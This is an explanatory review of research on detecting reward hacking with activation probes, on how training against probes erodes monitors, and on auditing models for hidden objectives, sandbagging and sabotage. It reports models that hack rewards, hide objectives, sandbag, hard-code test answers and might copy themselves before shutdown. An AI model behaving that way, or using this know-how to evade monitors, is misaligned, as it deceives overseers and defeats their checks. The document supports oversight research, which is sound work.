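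In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared a monitor before hacking was common. Their method, *representational effective theory*, compresses the history of a model's activations into a short list of numbers (128 in this case) called a macrostate. The idea comes from physics, where physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule. A second network learns to predict the next macrostate from the current one. For the monitor, they used labelled examples to train the first number in the macrostate to be a hacking score.

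Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the monitor's training examples. About half used an exploit, and the rest either considered one and rejected it or solved the problem without mentioning one. The researchers ran the examples through GPT-OSS-20B and trained the monitor on the model's activations. This model hacked in only 5 of 1,995 responses. They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that hacked about half the time after 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

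The monitor caught all 278 hacked responses in the test and flagged 14 of the 275 others, a false alarm rate of 5.1%. Ten of those 14 contained passages that a judge model had marked as being about hacking. The monitor also outperformed a linear probe and a mean-difference direction trained on the same texts. This is good evidence that a monitor can keep working after a training run that had no access to it. But the result covers one update with one random seed, and the researchers had looked at the updated model's responses before settling on the alarm threshold. The example texts also used the same three exploits that the model's prompt described, so the test covered hacks the researchers had anticipated.

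Ustaomeroglu and Qu's evidence for earlier warning within a response comes from a version of the method trained without hacking labels. They lined up the 278 hacked responses at the first token marked as hacking and averaged each response's similarity to groups of macrostates associated with hacking. The average similarity rose before that token. However, they acknowledge that the labels leave out passages where the model only considers a hack, so the text before that token may already discuss one. The average also included only responses that went on to hack. Without the same curve for responses in which the model considered a hack and rejected it, we can't tell how often the similarity rises without a hack following.

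Jiang, Li and colleagues (*HACKTRACE*, 2026) tested detectors on unfinished code that Qwen3-8B wrote under prompts that permitted shortcuts. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.949 when the model was three quarters of the way through its final turn, and 0.987 at the end. They point out that these scores don't measure how far in advance the detector can warn of a shortcut, because the model may have already written it. On finished code, a detector that combined activations with features of the files caught 99% of shortcuts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

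Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when hacks are rare. Suppose 25 of 10,000 responses are hacks, as in GPT-OSS-20B before the update. A monitor with a 5.1% false alarm rate would flag about 508 honest responses along with the 25 hacks. At 1%, it would still flag about 100 honest responses, so most alarms would be false early in training, when a warning is most useful.

### What a direction may be reading instead

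An activation direction meant to detect hacking can track the problem's topic instead. Suppose a model hacks in 90 of 100 rollouts on a hard problem and 10 of 100 on an easy one. A detector that only distinguishes the two problems would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all the rollouts, but 0.5 on either problem alone. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by comparing hacks and honest attempts on the same problem and averaging the results. Testing on new topics is another safeguard. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes that predicted whether a response would pass or fail a review scored 88.2% on familiar topics and 81.0% on new ones.

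Style and length can mislead a monitor in the same way. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's training texts, the median hack was 805 words long and the median honest solution about 1,080, so a monitor that read whole responses could have learned to tell hacks from honest solutions partly by length.

A direction meant to detect reward hacking may also respond whenever the model is making a decision, whether or not it hacks. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built one direction from passages where a model hacked and another from passages where it declined to. The two had a cosine of 0.35, so an activation that moves one unit along the "decline" direction also moves 0.35 units along the "hack" direction. The shared part may reflect the end of a line of reasoning, since both kinds of passage often come just before the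 model acts. An auditor who compares hacks only with ordinary reasoning could therefore mistake a decision not to hack for a hack. Meek and colleagues canceled the shared part by subtracting one direction from the other.

Another error arises when the same judge supplies both the training labels and the outcome. If a judge treats every mention of a test file as hacking, a probe trained on its labels will learn to do the same and look accurate when that judge also labels the test data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor had an AUROC of 0.995 for single tokens, but Claude Sonnet 5 had labeled the reasoning in both the training and test texts. Their result for whole responses is more reliable because fixed rules, not the judge, decided which responses were hacks. In PRIME, the complete tests defined hacking, so the lead over hacking doesn't depend on the judges. But the judges' scores of the answers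 also supplied the labels for the directions, so the agreement between the table's two columns isn't independent confirmation.

How well a detector works also depends on whether its training labels record attempts or only successes. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors with only successful exploits labeled as hacking, so a model that deleted a test and still failed counted as honest. On problems where the model could edit the tests, these detectors ranked attempted shortcuts with an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.65. Detectors trained on attempts reached 0.96 or more. Most attempts had failed, so training on success-only labels had led the detectors to treat tampering as usually honest.

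Choosing the layer after seeing the results can make a useless direction look informative. With 50 hacks and 50 honest texts, the AUROC of a worthless detector has a standard deviation of about 0.058. If an auditor tries 40 layers and their errors are independent, the highest AUROC will average about 0.63. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar errors, but the auditor still needs to choose the layer on one set of data and report the result on another. Choosing the layer afterwards can also distort the timing of a rise. Beigi and colleagues report the three rises in activations at three different layers, and picking the layer with the earliest rise could make activations seem to rise a few steps before the answers show hacking.

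The method that performs best on a validation set may not perform best in a new setting. Jiang and colleagues used a validation set to choose between ways of combining token scores. On a different coding benchmark, the chosen method had an AUROC of 0.634, while a rejected one reached 0.917.

### Testing lead time on new runs

To establish a lead time, researchers have to fix the direction, layer and alarm threshold using some training runs, then apply them unchanged to others. None of these activation studies reports such a test across training steps. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran a similar test in *SimHack* using only behaviour. They fitted a simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacks would make up at least half of a 4-billion-parameter model's rollouts under eight training recipes not used to fit it.

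The median prediction was off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, because repeated runs of the same recipe can begin hacking at quite different steps. A lead measured on one or two runs is therefore weak evidence. An activation reading would also have to improve on a forecast from behaviour to justify the extra work. The initial hacking rate alone is too easy a baseline, since *SimHack* found that this rate doesn't determine when hacking takes over.

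Researchers need to define the start of hacking before they see the training curves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a judge that gave a bonus for a known bias, such as self-praise. They defined the start of hacking as the first step when two measures both passed a threshold: the gap between the reward with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring outputs that showed the bias. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds set in advance. In one run, the estimated starts all fell between steps 91 and 95, but in another they ranged from 301 to 443. An activation signal that appeared 40 steps before the estimated start would be convincing in the first run, but in the second that lead would be smaller than the uncertainty about when hacking began.

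Two of the eight runs never developed reward hacking. Runs like these are needed to count false alarms, but two are far too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

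## Re-testing monitors after training

After training, a probe for reward hacking may give low scores because the model has stopped hacking or because the probe has stopped working. Behavioural tests can show whether the hacking stopped. An auditor has to test the probe on examples with known labels to find out whether it still works.

If the probe fails, the model may still represent the concept in a form that another detector can read. Fel and colleagues describe five levels of re-testing, each letting the auditor change more of the original monitor than the one before.

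### The five levels

| Level | Detector | What it suggests if this is the first one that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The model's activations still suit the probe |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept has moved to another direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still holds the concept, in a form that linear probes miss |
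| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The tested probes can't read the concept at the original layer, but the model carries it elsewhere |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The text or image shows the concept, but no tested probe found it inside the trained model |

The auditor needs labelled examples that were not used to train the model or its probe, some for fitting new probes and the rest for testing them. Testing on fresh examples is essential because activations have so many entries. Mistral-7B's have 4,096, so a linear probe fitted to a thousand examples can usually reproduce any labels, even random ones. Answers to the same prompt should all go in the same set, or the probe may score well just by recognising the prompt.

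The auditor then runs the same texts through the starting checkpoint and the trained one, so any change in a probe's accuracy must come from the activations. A second test should use the trained model's own responses, because only those will contain hacks that the model has learned to disguise in its wording. In their monitor tests on language models, Fel and colleagues mostly used texts that the trained model hadn't written. Those tests measure changes in activations but can't show whether new wording would evade the probe.

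A nonlinear probe can detect hacking even when no linear probe can. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, each 1 or −1, that match when the model is hacking and differ when it is honest. Hacks then produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and honest work produces (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If all four are equally common, both groups average (0, 0) and no linear probe can rank hacks above honest work better than chance. But a nonlinear probe can learn to use the product of the two entries, which is 1 for every hack and −1 for all honest work.

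If no probe works at any layer, the concept may be gone, or the model may represent it in a form the auditor didn't test for. Fel and colleagues don't claim that their levels cover every possibility. For example, a model could spread a concept across several token positions, and a probe that reads one position at a time would miss it. The auditor can't rule this out by using a separate model to find the concept in the text, because that doesn't show what the trained model represents.

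### Countdown

In the Countdown experiment, the model could find the target number by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of rollouts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Every penalty based on a probe or a similar direction suppressed the behaviour, and by the end of training the models solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without the file. Removing the rollouts that opened the file from training, without using any internal signal, worked in only one of three seeds.

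The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the models hadn't trained on, where another forbidden file held the solution. The starting model opened that file in 30% of episodes, the model trained with ordinary GRPO in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%.

How well the original probe worked after training depended on how the penalty was applied. Fel and colleagues measured the probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on forbidden and permitted file calls, with chance at 0.5. When gradients flowed through the probe's score, balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 over 150 updates. With the other internal penalties, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint they tested. These figures are averages over three seeds.

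So the model had really stopped opening the file, but the original probe could no longer have confirmed this in the run with the direct gradient. An auditor who saw only the probe's failure might have wrongly concluded that the model was hiding its hacking.

Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the alarm threshold, so a uniform drop in scores can make the damage look worse than it is. The auditor should report both. If AUROC is still high, resetting the threshold may be enough, which takes far fewer labels than fitting a new probe. In Countdown, the new probe's direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original's, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 under the other penalties, so the damage probably went beyond a shift in the scores.

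Countdown also gave the model an easy alternative to cheating. The prompt contained a range of numbers, and the target was always the lowest. A model that noticed this could earn full reward without the file, and the researchers counted that as honest solving. Once the model had found this pattern, it had little reason to return to the file. The result may not hold for tasks where honest work is difficult.

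### Harmlessness

In their harmlessness experiments, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B modified to rarely refuse requests. One approach penalised the models through a probe at layer 19, with gradients flowing into the activations. On 1,000 held-out answers, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. This happened whether the researchers kept the training probe fixed or refitted it after every update. A new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

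When the researchers used the same kind of probe as a reward, with no gradient through its score, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. They also added the direct gradient to a training method that otherwise read a frozen copy of the model. With the gradient added, the original probe's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama.

Every harmlessness result comes from one seed per setting. If half of the 1,000 answers were harmful, an AUROC of 0.87 would have a standard error of about 0.01 from the choice of answers alone. A fall to 0.60 is far too large to be explained by that sampling error, and it occurred in both models. But a difference between 0.84 and 0.86 could easily disappear in another training run.

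As in Countdown, behaviour improved while the monitor got worse. Harmfulness on a standard set of dangerous requests, scored from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama. These figures come from the best checkpoints that stayed useful and answered at least 80% of safe prompts.

Original probes also lost accuracy well beyond the penalised layer, from about layer 6 onwards, so an auditor couldn't have solved the problem by switching to an old probe a few layers away. After 400 updates, the original layer-19 probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as they did for a model trained without any harm penalty. The concept had therefore mostly moved to other linear directions.

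A change of direction doesn't always break the original probe. In the runs with a direct gradient, the difference between average harmful and average safe activations rotated by up to 62° on Mistral and 58° on Llama. With a reward from a frozen copy, it rotated by about 50° on Mistral, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. For example, suppose the difference was (1, 0) before training and is (1, 1.2) afterwards. It has turned by about 50°, but a probe that uses only the first entry still measures a gap of 1. Auditors therefore need to test the probe even if they have measured the angle.

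### Longer activations and a misleading loss

Training through the probe also made a low loss misleading. As the activations' norms grew, more tokens exceeded the norm limit described earlier, and the code excluded them from the penalty. The penalty on each remaining token was max(0, 1 + probe score), so it was zero once the score fell to −1 or below.

An activation's length can distort the loss even for tokens below the limit. If a linear probe has no constant term, doubling the activation's length doubles the probe's score. A score of −0.4 becomes −0.8, and the penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.2 even though the activation's direction hasn't changed.

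With the frozen-copy reward, Llama's activation norms stayed within 3% of the starting model's. In the long run with direct gradients, the researchers tracked only tokens below the limit, so their measurements can't show how much the largest activations grew. An auditor who has the checkpoints should plot the activation norms of all tokens at each layer.

### Bird images

The clearest case of a concept that linear probes can't detect comes from an image classifier. Fel and colleagues trained the vision model DINOv2 to distinguish land birds from water birds, using 2,066 images in which every land bird had a land background and every water bird a water background, so the images could be classified from the background alone. On test images with all four combinations of bird and background, ordinary training gave an accuracy of only 51.6% on the worst combination.

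One method the researchers tried was LEACE, which transforms activations so that their average is the same with and without a concept. After they applied it at layer 9 and trained the model, the original probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe at the same layer had more than 0.98. Within two layers, both linear probes worked again, because the network had turned the information back into a linear form. An auditor who stopped after the linear tests at layer 9 would have concluded that the model no longer represented the background.

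LEACE removes information directly, so this result doesn't show that a penalty on a probe's score would have the same effect. The researchers also penalised the classifier according to how much its output depended on the background. At layer 9, those penalties left the original probe with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.0 and raised accuracy on the worst combination to between 85.9% and 93.8%. The probe could still read the background easily, but the classifier relied on it much less. A successful probe shows that information is present, but an auditor needs a behavioural test to find out whether the model uses it.

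Some penalties had a different effect at the model's last layer. One multiplied the output's sensitivity to the background by how strongly the activation encoded the background. The model could reduce this product by no longer encoding the background, and after training with this penalty, both the original probe and a new nonlinear probe failed. Fel and colleagues take this as evidence that the layer no longer contained the information. Other penalties at the last layer left the original probe's score near 1.0. The main comparisons on bird images average three seeds, unlike the harmlessness results.

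### When training without a probe damages the monitors

A failed monitor doesn't prove that an internal signal entered training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) trained the one-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B to respond less toxically to toxic comments. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two responses to the same prompt. The starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the two scored most and least toxic formed the pair. A text classifier scored the responses in one run, and one or ten probes scored them in the others.

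They then tested the training probes, two held-out probes from before training, and two new probes fitted to the trained model. Before training, 23% of responses were toxic.

| Source of the scores | Toxic responses after training | AUROC of training probes | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
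| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The monitors got worse in the run that had used no probe, and retraining didn't repair them. The study used one seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy. Successful training also leaves fewer toxic responses for fitting a new probe. If they retrained on 500 responses, as they had for the original probes, about 55 would have been toxic after classifier-based training, compared with about 115 before. This may explain some of the drop in performance, but the one-probe run would have had only about 70 toxic responses, and its new probes did much better.

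Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on the probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. This is speculative, because in every run the model trained only on pairs of texts, not on the probe's scores. When Fel and colleagues used a text classifier to choose preference pairs for Mistral and Llama, they didn't find similar damage, and the original probe stayed at 0.86 to 0.87. The two studies differ in model size, length of training and target behaviour, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

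In a separate experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and sent gradients through a probe to discourage toxicity. Retrained probes had AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.973, compared with 0.958 after ordinary fine-tuning. Retraining seems to have recovered the monitor here, but the experiment is a weak test of whether monitors survive stronger pressure, because the penalty lowered the rate of toxic responses only from 38% to 35%, a difference of three responses in a test of 100.

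The most useful comparison for an auditor is a run with the same data and training length but no internal signal. If the probe fails after both runs, ordinary training may be responsible. If it fails only after the run with the signal, the signal is more likely the cause, as long as the difference is larger than the normal variation between seeds.

### Refitting needs trustworthy labels

A new probe can recover a concept only if the auditor knows which examples contain it. This was easy to determine in the experiments so far. The Countdown logs recorded which file the model opened, the bird images came with known backgrounds, and a classifier could judge whether text was toxic. An auditor who wants to detect deception may have no comparable source of labels, since a probe is most valuable when the text doesn't reveal whether the model is deceiving anyone.

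Random labelling errors are the less serious problem. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and a share e of the labels wrong at random, a probe with a true AUROC of A would appear to have

$$A_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

A perfect probe tested on labels with 10% errors would score 0.90. The auditor would underestimate the probe but could still see that it worked.

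Systematic labeling errors can make a poor probe look perfect, for example when the same judge labels both the training and test data. Suppose a model deceives the user in 100 rollouts and admits this in its reasoning in 60 of them. An auditor who labels rollouts by reading the reasoning will mark the other 40 as honest. A new probe trained on these labels might then learn to detect admissions rather than deception. It would have an AUROC of 1.0 on test data labeled the same way, but its true AUROC would be about 0.80 because it would miss all 40 deceptions that the model didn't admit. Taking the labels from the original probe's alarms would create a similar problem, because the new probe would learn to miss the same cases as the old one.

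The choice of examples can also make recovery look easier than it is. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised a model's reliance on a direction for sycophancy. In a single training run, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe scored 1.0. But the test answers came from ten stock sentences, five in which the model gave way, such as "I stand corrected", and five in which it held firm. The new probe could have learned to recognise these phrases, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would detect a model that gave way in different words.

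Auditors can partly solve this by reusing texts that people labelled before training, as Fel and colleagues did, because the labels stay correct when a new model reads the texts. However, a model that reads about deception isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, and reading about deception may produce different activations from deceiving. Auditors can also build tasks in which logs or hidden tests show what the model did, but they may need many rollouts. If a trained model cheats in 0.4% of rollouts, it takes about 12,500 to collect 50 examples.

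An auditor can also build a probe without any examples of the bad behaviour. Anthropic did this for "sleeper agents", models that it had deliberately trained to follow a dangerous hidden goal when a trigger appeared. It compared activations on generic pairs of exchanges, such as answering yes or no to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The resulting probes predicted with AUROCs above 0.99 when the models would misbehave, although the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour. These models had not been trained against a probe, so the result doesn't show that generic pairs would still work after such training. An auditor also still needs some known cases of misbehaviour to measure how accurate a generic probe is.

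### Is training on internal signals itself a fault?

Some people consider any training on internal signals a mistake, whatever the later tests show. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that penalising the bad thoughts a detector finds produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect, and wrote that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the tools they use to see how it got there. He reasons that developers need those tools to discover misbehaviour, and that training on them makes them unreliable when they matter most.

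One argument for the rule is that it leaves developers something to check after training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. If training has also targeted the activations, there is no deeper level left to check. The rule is also practical because a developer can follow it without first working out how much damage each method would do.

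Those who want more research reply that all training relies on imperfect measures, including ratings of a model's behaviour, and that experiments are needed to determine whether internal signals are worse than the alternatives. Fel and colleagues argue that monitors fail in recognisable ways, and that a suitable test can detect each one. They add that existing methods already threaten monitorability, for instance when developers adjust rewards in response to the hacks they observe. But they say that their list of failures may be incomplete, and that their results may not hold for the largest models and longest training runs.

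Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simply sending gradients through a probe teaches a model to fool it, and favours methods that don't work against what the task is teaching. It reports that the company's hallucination training, in which the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Much of the favourable evidence, including Fel and colleagues' paper, comes from Goodfire, which develops such training methods as a business and so has a stake in the answer.

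Goodfire also proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Tools used during training must use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can take much longer. Developers could train with simple tools and reserve more powerful ones for the test, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals or models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical for now and says they would need extensive testing before use in a frontier model. It also acknowledges that many tools share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent the two sets can be.

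Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward version of training on internal-state signals is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks a different design could avoid the most obvious failure. In his account of the human brain, beliefs and desires are separate and are updated in different ways, so a reward that depends on reading a person's beliefs can change their desires without directly changing those beliefs.

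A language model has no such separation. The same weights produce its activations and its choices, so even a detached score can change the activations. Byrnes found a gap in his argument after publishing it. If a system happens to carry out a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward will reinforce that plan, even in the brain-like design. He still considers the design worth studying because the reward wouldn't directly create such a plan.

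### Does a held-out monitor survive?

Much of this dispute depends on whether any held-out monitor still works after training. If one does, the developer has given up only one detector, perhaps in return for better behaviour. Otherwise, nobody can use the model's internals to check whether its behaviour has really improved.

The evidence is better for newly fitted probes than for old ones. In the harmlessness runs, many of the original probes at layers other than 19 lost accuracy even though the penalty didn't use them. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes did better, with AUROCs of 0.938 and 0.994 after probe-based preference training, but no gradient had passed through a probe in those runs. New linear probes worked well in Countdown and the harmlessness runs even after training with a direct gradient. But fitting them required correct labels, and an observer could also have recognised the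 concepts from the text.

An auditor can test in advance how independent two monitors are by measuring how often each catches cases the other misses. Suppose the training monitor misses 50 of 200 known hacks and the held-out monitor misses 40. The held-out monitor catches 80% overall, but if 35 of its misses are among the training monitor's 50, it catches only 15 of those 50, or 30%. Training against the training monitor tends to leave behind the hacks it misses, so the 30% matters more than the 80%.

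Overlap before training doesn't show whether both monitors will get worse together during training, so the auditor needs to re-test both on checkpoints from the run. None of these experiments tested whether the more powerful tools that Goodfire would reserve for the final check still work after training against a probe. They also don't show whether a deception probe still works when the model has learned to deceive without any sign in its text. For now, training on an internal signal is a good reason to re-test every monitor that reads the model. Continuing to rely on the original monitor without re-testing is a more serious fault than training on the signal.

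## Auditing a finished model without its training records

An outside auditor may get only the finished model. Without logs or earlier checkpoints, the auditor can't trace what data went in or compare monitors before and after training. The auditor can still test behaviour by sending prompts and, with access to the weights, can also read activations, fit new probes and fine-tune copies of the model.

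These methods can reveal that a model has a tendency. They are much worse at revealing where the tendency came from.

### One behaviour, several possible histories

Suppose a model states wrong answers with great confidence. Its developer may have rewarded low entropy, human raters may have preferred answers that sounded sure, or the model may have learned the habit by imitating an older model's transcripts. All three histories could lead to the same answers on every question the auditor asks.

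An observation favours one training history only to the extent that it is more likely under that history than under the others. If 60% of models trained on a confidence reward are overconfident, and so are 50% of other models, finding overconfidence multiplies the odds of a confidence reward by 1.2. An auditor who had put the probability of a confidence reward at 10% would raise it to about 12%. A broken probe is also weak evidence, because ordinary training on text can break one too.

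An auditor can distinguish between possible causes of a model's behaviour by finding a situation in which they predict different results. For example, a model may have learned a fixed set of habits that its reward model liked, or it may have learned to do whatever it thinks reward models like. The two kinds of model behave alike until someone tells them about a new reward-model preference, which only the second kind would adopt.

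### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model of the second kind and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The researchers began with Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained the model on synthetic articles, memos and abstracts that presented these errors as real. Then they used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of the errors and not to reveal that it was doing so.

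The other five errors served as a test, and the model started exploiting those too, although no training had rewarded it for that. It also exploited new errors described in its prompt, more often than it followed the equivalent biases of other groups, such as mathematicians. A version not trained on the synthetic documents did this much less. The model had therefore learned a general objective, and the researchers knew what it was.

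The teams did not. Three received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which about one in 10,000 pretraining documents was synthetic. The fourth, made up of researchers outside Anthropic, could only prompt the model.

| Team | Access | Route | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Found a feature that responds to reward-model errors, and through it the synthetic documents | 1.5 |
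| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Listed odd behaviours, then found a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Got the model to mention reward models, then searched the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find the objective | Over 70 |

Team 3 used *prefilling*, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Its prefill imitated a private note in which the model reminded itself what not to mention. (The team actually reached the documents slightly earlier by a fluke, because the language model that wrote them kept reusing the same invented names. It was about to search for "reward model" anyway.)

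Team 1's speed may be weaker evidence for interpretability than it seems. Marks and colleagues later searched the training data by meaning, an ordinary method that doesn't use the audited model, and a synthetic document ranked 20th. Their query was the same sentence that Team 1 had fed to the model.

For an auditor without records, the comparison between Teams 3 and 4 is more informative. Team 3 had the weights but only used prompts, so the main difference in what the two teams used was the training data. This is weak evidence, because it compares just two teams made up of different people, but it fits what went wrong for Team 4. Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The team couldn't rule out that someone had trained each quirk directly, and checking the training data would often have let them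 do so.

The task was possible using prompts alone. In follow-up tests, the researchers had the model write both sides of the conversation. The simulated user revealed the invented errors in 1.2% of transcripts, and the assistant did so in 0.2%. Giving the model plain text to complete, with no chat format, revealed them in 11.4% of attempts. However, the model also revealed them in 2.4% of responses to an empty prompt, because it was trained on so many documents that described them explicitly.

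If training had penalised a model through a probe, the model would probably have read nothing about the penalty. These methods extract knowledge that a model can put into words, and this model might have no such knowledge of the penalty. In that respect, the game was easier than detecting pressure on internal states.

### Automated auditors and their tools

People can play an auditing game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes language-model agents that can start afresh each time. One of them solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so these rates may be too high. Success depended on interpretability tools and on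 searching the training data, and an auditor without records can't search that data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had no training data to search. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

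With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful additions were tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, which raised the success rate to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for writing the user's turns and 51.6% for prefilling. Without the helper, the same three techniques did not raise the success rate. The agent did not try text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

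Tools that read or changed activations did worse than these, and whether they helped depended on how the model was trained. On models taught from documents, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confession was weaker, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points when that training was stronger. On models taught from conversations with the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

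The audits fell short partly because the agent made poor use of what it found. One model secretly hard-coded the answers to test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and stronger agents may narrow it.

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior to find, and the scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses. The success rates therefore don't measure how often auditors raise false alarms. To measure that, a test would also need models with no hidden behavior.

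*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were innocent but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three innocent models. Probes for deception pointed to the right model on many tasks, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

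The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. That is a problem for an auditor who has to identify which model was sandbagging, though it hardly matters to a developer who only wants to remove the sandbagging.

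Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a researcher who reviewed the results identified all five models within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages obscured it because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often. Auditors should therefore read the worst transcripts as well as check the mean score.

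A low score can also mean that the test didn't work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits in 16 scenarios, including one that tests whether a model would copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so their scores are poor evidence of what they would do if they had noticed.

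### Teaching copies opposite beliefs

An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also change what it believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. A model that seeks reward is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because a good grader rewards the intended behaviour.

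The auditor makes two copies of the model. One copy trains on synthetic documents describing a world in which the grader rewards one coding style, say list comprehensions, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy trains on documents that say the reverse. There are about 4,600 documents for each party's preference, and they never show a model acting on it. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the auditor computes

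$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the first and second copies use list comprehensions. The first copy learned that the grader favors them. Each term is the log-odds of a rate, which allows fair comparisons between rates near 0 or 1 and rates in the middle. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference.

The documents give users and the grader opposing preferences so that a shift towards the grader's preference can't be explained by a wish to please users. In an earlier version, the documents gave only one party's preference. A model that wanted to please users also shifted its behaviour, because it could reasonably infer that users would like whatever the grader liked.

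The researchers first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. An auditor facing an unknown model would still have got the wrong answer.

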